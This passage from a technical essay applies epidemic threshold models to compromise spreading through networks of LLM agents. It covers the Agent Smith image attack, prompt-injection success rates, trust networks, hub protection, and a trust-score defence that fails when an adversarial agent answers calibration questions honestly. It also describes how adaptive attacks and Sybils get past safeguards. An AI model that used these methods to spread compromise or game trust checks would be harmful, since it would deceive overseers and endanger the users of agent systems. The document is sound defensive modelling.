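An R of 2 requires coverage above 50%, an R of 4 above 75%, and an R of 10 above 90%. The threshold rises quickly and then flattens as R increases, so an error in R matters much more when R is small. If R is estimated at 1.2 but is actually 1.5, the required coverage doubles from 17% to 33%.

An outbreak that dies out can still do harm. When R after protection is 0.8, one compromised agent leads on average to a chain of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, counting itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the start of such a chain separately from its spread, because an agent may adopt an unsafe strategy without an attacker. Coverage of the kind described here does not prevent these spontaneous failures. If 10 agents a day fail this way and each starts a chain averaging 5 agents, an average of 50 agents a day become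 compromised, even though every chain dies out.

### Protection that works imperfectly

Few safeguards stop everything. If protection has an effectiveness of E, the condition becomes R × (1 − Ev) < 1, and the required coverage is

v > (1 − 1/R) / E.

With an R of 4 and an effectiveness of 90%, coverage must exceed 83% instead of 75%. With an effectiveness of 75% or less, even protecting every agent is not enough to stop the outbreak. A modeller can therefore rule out any safeguard with an effectiveness of 1 − 1/R or less before running a simulation, unless something else also lowers R.

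A safeguard that is "80% effective" can work in two ways. It may block every exposure for 80% of the agents that have it and do nothing for the other 20%, which epidemiologists call all-or-nothing protection. Or it may cut the chance that any one exposure succeeds by 80% for every agent that has it, which they call leaky protection. The threshold formula is the same for both, but the outcomes differ greatly when protection is below the threshold.

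Take an R of 10 and give every agent a safeguard that is 80% effective. R falls to 2 in both cases, so an outbreak is still possible. Under all-or-nothing protection, only a fifth of the agents can ever become compromised, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of them, or 16% of the population. Under leaky protection every agent remains somewhat vulnerable, and the outbreak reaches about 80% of the whole population. (Both figures assume that recovered agents resist the same attack.)

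Cutting a channel is close to all-or-nothing protection. When Wu and colleagues disconnected one software container from the network, it could no longer read a file from another container. Safeguards that rely on the model's judgement are more likely to be leaky. For example, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* tests a form of "vaccination" that gives agents false memories of having handled malicious input safely. A vaccinated agent still reads malicious messages and has to resist each one.

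A modeller needs to know whether protection is all-or-nothing or leaky, and a single round of testing can't show which. If 20 out of 100 protected agents fail a test, the modeller can repeat it on all 100. Some of the other 80 will fail this time if protection is leaky, whereas only the same 20 can fail if it is all-or-nothing.

### Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) derived an early threshold of this kind for agents built on language models. The agents could process text and images, and each kept an "album" of recent images in its memory. In every round, the program randomly paired the agents, with one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner chose an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer replied and stored the image. The attack was an image that made agents behave harmfully and that questioners tended to choose, so it spread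 from album to album.

Their equation for the spread is

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Here *c* is the share of agents that carry the image and *t* is time in chat rounds. β is the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a pair consists of a questioner with the image and an answerer without it. The 2 appears because there are half as many pairs as agents.

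When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and their share grows only if β/2 is greater than γ. The image therefore dies out if

β ≤ 2γ.

This is the usual threshold in different notation. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, asks questions in half of them and passes the image on with probability β each time, so R = β/(2γ). If β exceeds 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at first.

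Protection was not part of the equation, but it is easy to add. If a share v of the agents never stores or forwards the image, the share still open to it falls from 1 − c to 1 − v − c. The image then dies out when

v ≥ 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the required coverage is 75%. Coverage of 50% would not stop the image from spreading, but it would indirectly protect the remaining agents, reducing the long-run share of carriers among them from 75% to 50%.

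Gu and colleagues chose 0.8 and 0.1 as default values for plotting the equation and did not measure them from their agents, so the 75% is only a worked example. The threshold for their agents was probably higher. An agent whose album holds ten images loses the harmful one only after receiving ten newer ones. Since it asks questions about as often as it answers them, it asks about ten questions in that time, which puts R near 10β. If β is close to 1, the required coverage is around 90%. With an album of two images, R is about 2β, which may explain why shrinking the album slowed the attack without stopping it. In one set-up, the smaller album reduced the share of agents behaving harmfully at round 16 from 78% to 54%.

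A separate parameter, α, is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round, and it does not affect the spread. In some runs with a weaker version of the attack, the image kept spreading rapidly while few agents produced the exact harmful output the researchers were counting. A modeller who counted only harmful outputs in such a run could conclude that the population had resisted the attack when most of it was carrying the image.

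Gu and colleagues simulated 2²⁰ agents, slightly more than the million in the paper's title, each running the open model LLaVA-1.5. The run lasted 32 chat rounds and took eight graphics processors nearly a month. After 22 rounds, about 96% of the agents were behaving harmfully. To save computing time, the researchers placed the image in 1,024 albums at the start, although the paper's opening figure describes a single seeded agent. They tested only one harmful output at this scale. The runs that started from one agent had populations of 256 and 1,024.

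This shortcut probably changed the timing more than the final result. The equation's growth is exponential at first, so starting from one agent instead of 1,024 would add about 14 rounds at the fastest possible rate of spread. But with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, spread from a single seed would die out by chance about one time in six, while spread from 1,024 seeds would practically never die out that way.

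Gu and colleagues checked their equation against a simulation of 16,384 agents with set values of α, β and γ, and the curves matched. The match supports the algebra but doesn't show that language-model agents have constant rates. They left open how to build a practical defence that satisfies β ≤ 2γ.

### From ten contacts to twenty

The equation in *Agent Smith* describes averages in a large population, so it can't give the chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak. A branching process is the right tool for calculating that chance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses one in a study of agents that trade on financial markets. Each compromised agent sends a message that *k* others read, and each reader has probability *p* of becoming compromised and passing the message on, so R = k × p.

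Let *q* be the chance that the chain started by one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of its k readers must either resist, with chance 1 − p, or become compromised and start a chain that itself dies out, with chance p × q. Therefore

q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ,

and the chance of a lasting outbreak is 1 − q, using the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

Wang and Saxena take p from published tests of how often planted instructions succeeded against recent models. The most resistant model in one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7% of the time. With 10 readers per message, R is then 1.07 and one seed has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak. With 20 readers, R is 2.14 and the chance is 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them 29.6% of the time, which makes the chance 97% with only 10 readers.

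These rates probably overestimate p, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge, because an agent that follows a planted instruction doesn't necessarily pass it on. But other tests give much higher rates for following harmful material. Wu and colleagues found that agents carried out prohibited actions in 40% to 95% of cases after receiving another agent's unsafe work in progress. At 20 contacts, p = 0.4 would give an R of 8 and a required coverage of 88%.

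With R at 2.14, coverage must exceed 1 − 1/2.14, or 53%. If protection is 90% effective, coverage must exceed 59%. The table applies the branching equation to several levels of coverage with perfect protection. The last column gives *z*, the risk that an unprotected agent is compromised, in a large population where readers are chosen at random and each compromised agent sends one message. An unprotected agent avoids compromise only if every harmful message it reads fails, so z = 1 − e^(−R(1 − v)z).

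| Coverage | R after protection | Chance that one seed starts an outbreak | Risk to an unprotected agent in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.14 | 85% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.71 | 72% | 70% |
| 40% | 1.28 | 42% | 41% |
| 50% | 1.07 | 13% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0% | – |

Protecting 40% of the agents already halves both the chance of an outbreak and the risk to unprotected agents when one occurs, and there is no sudden change at the 53% threshold. A population can therefore have substantial indirect protection below the threshold, so anyone who claims herd immunity should say whether they mean that outbreaks are impossible or only rarer and smaller.

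### Why better models may not help

Because R is the product of k and p, growth in one can cancel a reduction in the other. Suppose developers cut the success rate from 10.7% to 1.07% while the number of readers per message grows from 20 to 200. R stays at 2.14 and the required coverage at 53%. The chance that one seed starts an outbreak falls only from 85% to 83%.

This could easily happen, since adding readers to a channel takes far less work than making a model ten times harder to fool. Wang and Saxena point to a forum in one trading simulation where every agent reads every post. The number of readers there grows with the population, so even at a success rate of 10.7%, R passes 1 once there are more than ten agents. With 1,000 agents, R is about 107, and protection would have to cover more than 99% of them. A safeguard that is 90% effective could not stop the outbreak even if every agent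 had it.

By the same arithmetic, limiting contacts could also stop an outbreak. If each message could reach at most nine readers, R would be 0.96 at the 10.7% rate, and no agent would need extra protection. However, agents that can reach fewer others may also do less useful work together.

The formula R = k × p counts one message per compromised agent. If agents stay compromised and keep sending messages, R is much higher. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies 5 contacts by a 40% success rate to get an R of 2.00 for the most resistant model it considers. In its projection, only 5% of compromised agents recover in each cycle, so an agent stays compromised for 20 cycles on average and makes contacts in all of them. Over that whole period R is 40, so the threshold is 97.5%, not the 50% that an R of 2 would imply. This fits the projection's outcome, in which about 95% of the agents end up compromised,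 compared with about half if R were 2.

### Trust, several channels and mixed populations

The calculations so far assume that every contact is equally likely to pass on harm. *Critical Mass*, Jenkins's paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, defines a reproduction number for "behavioral corruption" that spreads through trust networks. It derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail, and proposes interventions inspired by vaccination. The abstract also says that simulations with different network shapes, agent designs and attacks support the theory.

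Trust can be included in R by multiplying each contact's chance of being compromised by its trust in the sender. In the case with 20 contacts and a 10.7% success rate, R falls from 2.14 to about 1.18 if half of the contacts give the sender a trust score of 0.9 and the other half 0.2. The required coverage then falls from 53% to 15%. But an attacker who can choose where to start will prefer an agent that everyone trusts. If all 20 contacts give that agent a score of 0.9, it compromises 1.9 others on average in the first step.

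Harm can also spread through several channels at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes technical links, such as shared credentials or tools, from persuasion, where a compromised agent asks another agent to do something and gives a plausible reason. The persuaded agent has no technical fault and acts within its own permissions. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others through technical links and 0.8 by persuasion, testing either channel alone would suggest that outbreaks die out, but the two together give an R of 1.6, so an outbreak can grow.

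Stopping the outbreak would then require protecting 38% of agents if the protection covered both channels. If it covered only persuasion, 75% would need protection, because protected agents could still be compromised through the technical links and then persuade others. If the technical links alone had an R above 1, no amount of resistance to persuasion would stop the outbreak.

A single R may not describe a network with different classes of agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a matrix in which each entry is the average number of agents in one class that a compromised agent in the same or another class compromises. The spectral radius of the matrix replaces R and is the factor by which the outbreak grows per generation once the mix of classes among compromised agents has settled.

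Suppose a compromised networked agent compromises, on average, 0.6 other networked agents and 1 isolated agent, while a compromised isolated agent compromises 0.5 networked agents and 0.2 other isolated ones. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, since 0.6 and 0.2 are both below 1. But the two classes also compromise each other, which raises the spectral radius to about 1.13, above the threshold of 1. Testing each class in its own sandbox would miss this. The paper's own example, which uses invented values for a well-controlled system, has a spectral radius of 0.38.

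If agents meet at random and the classes differ only in how easily they become compromised, an average success rate gives the correct threshold and the matrix is unnecessary. If agents also differ in how many contacts they have, the threshold can be considerably higher, and it matters which agents receive protection.

### When the formula fails

In small populations, the average outbreak size is a poor predictor of any one outbreak. When R after protection is 0.9, a chain reaches 10 agents on average. That is negligible in a population of 10,000, but a team of 12 could have most of its members compromised in a single unlucky run, even though it is safe according to the formula. The branching process also does not account for the chain running out of new agents to compromise. For a group of this size, the modeller should treat the threshold as a rough guide and report how often the simulation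 ends with, for example, more than half of the team compromised.

Repeated contacts can make the formula wrong in either direction. In the first section's example, a compromised agent had a 0.3 chance of passing on harm each round and a 0.1 chance of recovering. Its R would be 3 if it met a new agent every round. If it met the same agent every round, it could compromise only that one, and would compromise 0.81 agents on average. Counting messages between the same few colleagues as separate contacts therefore makes R too high.

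Leaky protection also becomes less effective with repeated exposure. A guard that cuts the chance of compromise from 50% to 5% per exposure is 90% effective in a single test. After five exposures, 97% of unprotected agents and 23% of protected ones have been compromised, so the guard is only 77% effective. An attack that can be repeated freely will eventually get past almost any safeguard that has some chance of failing on each attempt.

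The calculations above also treat exposures as independent, which is doubtful when agents share a model. A success rate of 10.7% could mean that every attack works on about one agent in nine, or that about one attack in nine works on every agent and the rest work on none. The average R at 20 contacts is 2.14 in both cases. In the second case, though, the attacks that work have an R of 20, and stopping them would require 95% coverage. An attacker who tried 20 different attacks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

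AI agents probably fall between the two extremes. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of the 15 trading designs they studied run on the same family of models, so an attack tuned to that family would succeed at a similar rate at almost every step. Mixing models may help less than hoped. Gu and colleagues split a population of agents evenly between two models and designed their image to work on both. Almost all the agents of both kinds became compromised.

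Safeguards can also share a weakness. If every protected agent uses the same filter, "90% effective" may mean that the filter stops nine out of ten attacks but fails against the tenth for every agent, however many agents have it. A simulation can represent this by randomly deciding whether the filter works once per attack, instead of once per agent, and reporting the worst runs alongside the average.

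R doesn't measure harm that spreads without compromising any agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that sold when prices fell pushed prices lower, which led others to sell. With no attacker, 400 such agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each agent was responding to a real price, so a filter against malicious messages would have had nothing to block. Trading limits enforced outside the model did work.

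Protection may also wear off. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a campaign protects 90% of the agents, but 1% of the protected agents lose their protection each day. Coverage falls below the threshold after 19 days. To hold it at 75%, owners would have to protect 3% of the unprotected agents every day. Agents that recover from an attack don't necessarily make up for these losses, since Wu and colleagues point out that recovery need not bring lasting immunity. The threshold is the same without such immunity, because it depends only on the early growth of the outbreak, but if coverage is below the threshold, the harm can persist indefinitely instead of burning out.

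Finally, the effectiveness E can change if attackers adapt. With R at 2.14 and an effectiveness of 90%, a coverage of 59% is enough. If attackers study the safeguard and reduce its effectiveness to 50%, the required coverage rises to 107%, so protecting every agent would still fail. This concern is realistic, because Wang and Saxena cite work in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Biological viruses also evolve around vaccines, but an attacker can test a new version against a copy of the safeguard before releasing it. A threshold calculated from last month's attacks therefore applies only to those attacks, and a simulation should let attackers respond to the protection before anyone concludes from it that the population is safe.

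## Choosing the contact network and placing the protection

The threshold formula 1 − 1/R works on many networks, but R depends on who is in contact with whom. Even when two populations face the same attack and have the same average number of contacts, protecting a random 40% of agents can end the outbreak in one but leave it growing fast in the other. The main reason is hubs, which are agents with far more contacts than most.

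### R when contacts are unequal

Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, solved the standard epidemic model for random networks in which agents have different numbers of contacts. His threshold corresponds to

R = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

Here k is an agent's number of contacts, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k over all agents, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k². T is the chance that a compromised agent passes the harm along a given link before recovering. If the chance of passing it along that link is r per round and the agent stays compromised for τ rounds, T = 1 − (1 − r)^τ. Because T covers the whole period, repeated messages to the same agent no longer count as separate contacts.

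The fraction after T is the average number of other contacts an agent has when the harm reaches it along a link. This is higher than the population average because an agent with 22 contacts has 11 times as many links through which harm can arrive as an agent with two. Harm therefore tends to reach hubs early, and each hub can then pass it along 21 other links.

Suppose two networks each have an average of 4 contacts per agent and a T of 0.5. In the first, every agent has exactly 4 contacts, so R = 0.5 × (16 − 4)/4 = 1.5, and random coverage of 33% is enough. In the second, 90% of agents have 2 contacts and 10% have 22. The average is still 4, but ⟨k²⟩ is 52, so R = 0.5 × (52 − 4)/4 = 6, and random coverage must reach 83%.

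A higher R doesn't necessarily mean a larger outbreak. Newman's equations predict that an outbreak without protection reaches 85% of the first network but only 63% of the second, where most agents have only two links that could bring harm. The second network is harder to protect at random because a few missed hubs can keep the outbreak going. When 40% of agents are protected at random, the first network has no large outbreaks, but an unprotected agent in the second still has a 41% chance of being reached if a large outbreak occurs.

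Newman found that T can vary from link to link without changing the result, provided it varies independently. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* confirms his threshold and final epidemic size. But independence is doubtful where agents trust hubs more than other agents. Suppose harm passes along a link 70% of the time when a hub sends it and 26% of the time otherwise. T still averages about 0.5 over all links, but R in the second network rises from 6 to 8.2, and the required random coverage rises from 83% to 88%.

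### Networks where random protection hardly works

In a scale-free network, the share of agents with k contacts is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power, usually between −2 and −3. There is no typical number of contacts, and the biggest hubs get bigger as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* showed that ⟨k²⟩, the average of k² across agents, also grows without limit, so even a very weak infection can persist in an infinitely large network. In its model, recovered nodes can catch the infection again, as an AI agent might after a memory wipe.

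They were trying to explain a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Some types survived for 14 months on average, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet these viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. A scale-free network would explain both facts, because weak infections persist in it at very low levels. This evidence is indirect, since they assumed that the contacts through which viruses spread are structured like the Internet.

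The missing threshold also matters less in networks of realistic size. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks*, the threshold for one standard scale-free network changes only with the logarithm of its size. With an average of 6 contacts and a spreading rate of 0.25 (the rate of transmission along a link divided by the recovery rate), their formula gives a required random coverage of about 71% for 10,000 agents, 81% for a million and 87% for a billion. Coverage below the threshold may also be tolerable, since random coverage of 75% in a very large network of this kind would leave only about 1% of the unprotected agents compromised at any moment.

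### Protecting the hubs first

In the two-class network, hubs are 10% of the agents but hold 55% of the link ends. Protecting 87% of the hubs, or about 9% of the population, lowers R to 1, and protecting all of them lowers it to 0.2. With all hubs protected, the two-contact agents' risk in an outbreak falls from 58% to almost zero, even though they have no safeguard themselves. To measure this indirect protection, the modeller should compare the same two-contact agents with and without hub protection. Comparing them with hubs would mix the effect of protection with the effect of having fewer contacts.

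Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared random protection with protecting the best-connected nodes first on two simulated networks, each with an average of 6 contacts per node. Where nodes had nearly equal numbers of contacts, protecting about 38% of them at random eliminated the infection, and choosing the best-connected first made no difference. On the scale-free network, protecting about 16% of nodes, starting with the best-connected, eliminated it. Their approximate formula would have given 7%, which is a reason to check such formulas against a simulation. On a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a quarter of the nodes at random cut the infection level by less than half, while protecting a very small share, chosen from the best-connected, prevented lasting infections.

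Hub protection has to work well, though. If every hub in the two-class network has a safeguard that blocks 80% of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed, R is still about 1.4. The safeguard would need to block 87% to bring R down to 1, and the attack will encounter it often.

The formula also assumes that a hub can use all its links. An AI agent with 22 contacts may have the time or budget to message only a few of them. If a compromised hub could spread the compromise to only two others on average, R in the two-class network would fall from 6 to about 1.3, and random coverage of about 25% would be enough. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* compares simulations with and without such a limit. Protecting the top 0.1% of nodes slowed the spread sharply when infected nodes could use all their links, but only slightly when every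 infected node was equally infectious. A modeller should therefore record how many messages an agent sends as well as how many contacts it has.

### Finding hubs without a map

A company that runs every agent on a platform can identify the hubs from its message logs, but when agents have different owners, nobody may have the full record. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes this as the general problem with targeted protection, which relies on information that is rarely available.

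Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a simple solution, acquaintance immunization, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. The program picks agents at random, asks each to name one of its contacts at random, and protects that contact. This doesn't require counting any agent's contacts. In the two-class network, a randomly chosen agent has a 10% chance of being a hub, while a contact chosen this way has a 55% chance.

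By Cohen and colleagues' equation, asking 39 questions per 100 agents would stop the outbreak in the two-class network. Some answers name the same agent, so this protects only 24% of all agents, but it protects 87% of the hubs. Cohen and colleagues also describe a stricter version that protects only agents named at least twice. By a rough calculation, that version would need to protect about 12% of agents but would take 64 questions per 100 agents.

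| Coverage needed to stop the outbreak | Every agent has 4 contacts | 90% have 2 contacts, 10% have 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents chosen at random | 33% | 83% |
| Randomly named contacts | 33% | 24% |
| Best-connected agents first | 33% | 9% |

For scale-free networks, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the method reduces the required coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) gives a similar figure of 20–25%. It also presents another method that uses only local information and works almost as well as targeting the hubs directly.

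Cohen and colleagues expected little manipulation because people would report on their acquaintances, not themselves. This is less reassuring for AI agents. If 30% of the identities are Sybils that name only one another, they receive 30% of the questions and are given safeguards that their owner can switch off.

### Clusters, changing contacts and shared boards

Newman's formula assumes that the network has almost no short loops, so two contacts of the same agent are rarely in contact with each other. Teams break this assumption. In the extreme case of closed groups of five, where each agent is in contact with the other four, the formula still gives an R of 1.5, but no outbreak can exceed five agents. Real teams have some outside links, but many attempts to pass on harm are still wasted on colleagues that another team member has already compromised. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free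 networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that scale-free networks with high clustering and correlated numbers of contacts have an epidemic threshold, unlike those with purely random links.

Changing contacts usually increase spread, because fewer attempts reach agents that are already compromised. Suppose each link carries a 6.7% chance of transmission per round and an agent stays compromised for 10 rounds, so that T, the chance of transmission over the whole period, is 0.5. With 4 fixed contacts, R is 1.5, but with 4 new contacts every round it is 4 × 10 × 0.067, or about 2.7. The share of agents that must be protected at random rises from 33% to 63%. A modeller who builds a fixed network from a month of logs could underestimate this share without noticing, and a list of hubs from the same logs may already be out of date.

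Some evidence from language models suggests that changing contacts matter, though it concerns conventions, not compromise. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents whose behaviour they had extracted from four language models. In each interaction, two agents tried to choose the same word. Reshuffling the links before every interaction sped up agreement in 31 of 42 comparisons, and the median speed-up across all 42 was 14%. Fixed neighbours had apparently sustained local agreements that conflicted with the rest of the population. But in one case, populations based on a Llama model agreed only when agents had a few fixed neighbours, and never when the links kept changing.

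A shared board, such as the trading forum that Wang and Saxena describe, reaches every agent at once. Add one to a population of 1,000 agents, and suppose that each compromised agent posts one message that compromises a reader only 0.2% of the time. That is still about two more compromised agents per post. In the network where everyone has 4 contacts, R rises from 1.5 to about 3.8, and the required random coverage from 33% to 73%. (R rises by more than two because an agent compromised through the board still has all four of its links to use.)

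The board weakens hub protection even more. In the two-class network, protecting every hub brings R down to 0.2, but each post would still compromise about 1.8 of the unprotected agents, so the outbreak would grow. The board is now the most important hub, and training agents to resist attacks won't protect it because it isn't an agent. A filter on the board would have to remove about 65% of the harmful posts to bring R below 1. An unplanned channel that all agents can read would have the same effect, so a network drawn from the official design may be badly wrong.

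### What tests with language models found

Experiments with real language models have mostly used far smaller networks. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six GPT-4o-mini agents that exchanged answers over ten rounds, with one attacker among them spreading false answers. In a simple fact-checking task, the normal agents' accuracy fell from 93% to 84% in a chain, from 94% to 80% when every agent was connected to every other, and from 95% to 67% in a "star".

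Yu and colleagues concluded that less connected networks tend to be safer. However, the fully connected network did better than the star on facts, and it had the highest accuracy of the five shapes on mathematics problems, though all five ended within three percentage points of one another there. In the abstract, they associate safety with a greater average distance from the attacker, but in the discussion they associate it with a smaller one.

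The attacker's position may explain the results in *NetSafe* better than the network's shape does. The paper's centrality and efficiency figures fit an attacker at the end of the chain, where only one agent hears from it directly, and at the centre of the star, where every other agent does. The figures also suggest that the star's outer agents were connected in a ring. If so, each outer agent would receive a third of its messages from the attacker, compared with a fifth in the fully connected network. An experiment would have to vary the attacker's position within each shape to separate the two effects.

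The results in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fit this explanation. Attacks generally succeeded less often as networks grew from 4 to 8 agents, because the additional sound agents diluted a single attacker's influence. Yu and colleagues found only limited benefits from adding sound agents, and in the star, going from 7 to 9 reduced accuracy. An attacker at the centre would still supply a third of each outer agent's messages no matter how many agents joined.

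The kind of harm matters too. In all five network shapes tested in *NetSafe*, a single attacker could hardly get agents to accept biased statements. In the formula, if T is close to zero, R is low on any ordinary network.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) finds that the ranking of networks changes with the task. On harmful browser tasks, a single agent carried out 10%, and agents in a fully connected mesh carried out fewer. On harmful operating system tasks, every network did worse than the single agent, which carried out 4.5%. The star carried out 9.1%, the mesh 13.6% and the chain 15.9%. These tests measure whether a team carries out a harmful request, not whether compromise spreads within it, so a chain could still be a good design for containing an outbreak.

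*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) comes closest to the calculations above. It estimates R for false claims spreading among six agents as 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a fully connected network and 1.21 in a "scale-free" one. The order is plausible, but six agents are too few to show how a scale-free network behaves, and an R estimated from so few is weak evidence about a large population. The paper also gives R without an attack as 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. Its defence, which combines trust scores, fact-checking and isolation of unreliable agents, lowered R in all three networks, leaving it below 1 in each. *AgentSafe* (2025) also reports that its defence helped in chains, rings, trees and fully connected networks of 4 to 10 agents. A good safeguard may therefore be useful on many networks even when the coverage it needs differs greatly between them.

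Passaro and colleagues simulated much larger networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when everyone could interact and slowest when each agent had only 4 contacts, which took about 12 times as long. The Llama model often broke this pattern, so a modeller who changes the language model should test the networks again. Hubs agreed slightly earlier than other agents, and a committed minority needed the fewest agents to overturn a convention when it occupied the hubs.

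### When the real network is unknown

The modeller often knows only roughly how many contacts an average agent has. In the two examples, agents averaged 4 contacts, but the required random coverage was 33% in one network and 83% in the other, so reporting the threshold from only one network would give a false impression of precision.

A small survey can narrow the range by asking each sampled agent for a random contact, as in acquaintance immunization, and counting that contact's other contacts. In a randomly linked network, the average count directly estimates (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, which would be about 3 in the first example and 12 in the second. This is better than counting the sampled agents' own contacts, because the sample can easily miss rare hubs. If 1% of agents are hubs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

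The modeller should then run the simulation on several networks that fit what is known. A reasonable set would include one with equal contacts, one with hubs, one with tight teams and one with a board that everyone reads, each tested with both fixed and changing links where both are plausible. Equal contacts are a poor default for open platforms. Passaro and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where hundreds of thousands of agents form highly hierarchical communities.

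The report should give the result for each network and the full range, since an average over invented networks has no clear meaning. If protecting 40% of agents at random stops the outbreak only when contacts are spread equally among agents, the claim that the population protects itself depends on an unchecked assumption about the network. The owners could measure the network, or choose protection that works on every network in the set, such as a filter on the board combined with safeguards for the agents that others name most often.

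## Testing whether a stubborn minority can turn the majority

As the first section noted, persuading an agent usually takes more than one contact. One reason is that sound contacts also influence the agent, which they don't in the infection models. If nine out of ten contacts repeat the majority's view, an agent that weighs all ten may ignore the dissenter. If several contacts dissent, the agent may switch sides and add to the pressure on its own neighbours.

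A minority can have almost no effect below a certain size and win over the whole population above it. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that overturns the majority in at least half the simulation runs. Unlike the coverage thresholds for infection, it can't be calculated from a reproduction number, so modellers need a rule for how agents weigh what they hear.

### Mixing beliefs by trust

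The sociologists Friedkin and Johnsen proposed such a rule in 1990 for human groups, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* applies it to language-model agents. Each agent holds a belief *b* between 0 and 1, such as the probability it assigns to one answer. In every round it computes

b(new) = γs + (1 − γ)[αb + (1 − α)n].

Here *s* is the agent's starting belief and *n* is the average of its neighbours' beliefs, weighted by how much it trusts each neighbour. γ is the agent's stubbornness, or its attachment to *s*. α is its inertia, or how much weight it gives to its current belief relative to its neighbours'.

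Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are all in contact with one another. A always assigns a probability of 1 to a false answer. B and C start at 0, trust both neighbours equally, and have a γ of 0.2 and an α of 0.5. Each round, their new belief is 20% their starting belief, 40% their current belief and 40% the average of their neighbours' beliefs. B and C reach 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 after one round, 0.32 after two and 0.39 after three. Their belief b eventually settles at 0.5, the solution to b = 0.4b + 0.4(0.5 + 0.5b).

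| Set-up | Final belief in the false answer |
|---|---|
| As described | B and C 0.50 |
| B and C give A a trust weight of only 0.1 | B and C 0.17 |
| A sits between B and C, which are not in contact | B and C 0.67 |
| A sits at the end of a line, next to B | B 0.43, C 0.29 |
| B and C have no stubbornness (γ = 0) | B and C 1.00 |

The last row is the most worrying. Without stubbornness, nothing pulls B and C back towards their starting beliefs, so A eventually convinces them completely. When their trust in A is reduced to 0.1, they pass the halfway point after 14 rounds instead of 3, but still end at 1. A trust rule that reduces a bad agent's weight without cutting it to zero therefore protects a group only if the other agents also have some independent reason to hold their position.

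In this model too, adding sound agents helps only in some networks. If 100 agents are all in contact and trust one another equally, A moves the others only to about 0.02. If A is at the centre of a star and the others hear only from A, they end at 0.67 however many there are. A talkative agent that always gets a fifth of everyone's attention would also keep its influence as the group grew.

This model has no critical mass of its own, since beliefs change smoothly as A's weight rises. A threshold appears only when agents have to choose an answer. At 0.5, B and C are exactly undecided, so slightly more trust in A would make both choose A's answer at once.

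### One adversary among language models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested the equation by having groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. In each round, every agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. The agents never saw the equation, which the researchers fitted to the reported beliefs afterwards.

Depending on the language model, the equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. However, beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so predicting no further change might have done nearly as well. The results support the shape of the equation, but its parameters were fitted to the same conversations they describe, so a modeller can't simply reuse them for a different group.

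The adversary was an agent instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut its peers. The researchers counted how many initially correct answers the other agents had changed to wrong ones by the last round, using only questions that the group answered correctly without an adversary. In groups of six, one adversary at the centre of a star turned 65% of the initially correct answers wrong, compared with 33% in a fully connected group and 24% at the edge of a star. The order is the same as in the three-agent example.

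They then tested a defence based on trust scores. The system's owner first gives the agents ten questions with known answers and sets each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. During the discussions, the owner attaches these scores to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to follow highly trusted agents over a simple majority. The defence worked well against an ordinary adversary, but it backfired badly when the adversary answered the ten test questions honestly. The table gives the share of correct answers that turned wrong.

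| Model | No trust scores | Scores from the test | Same scores, adversary honest in the test | Scores also updated later, same adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

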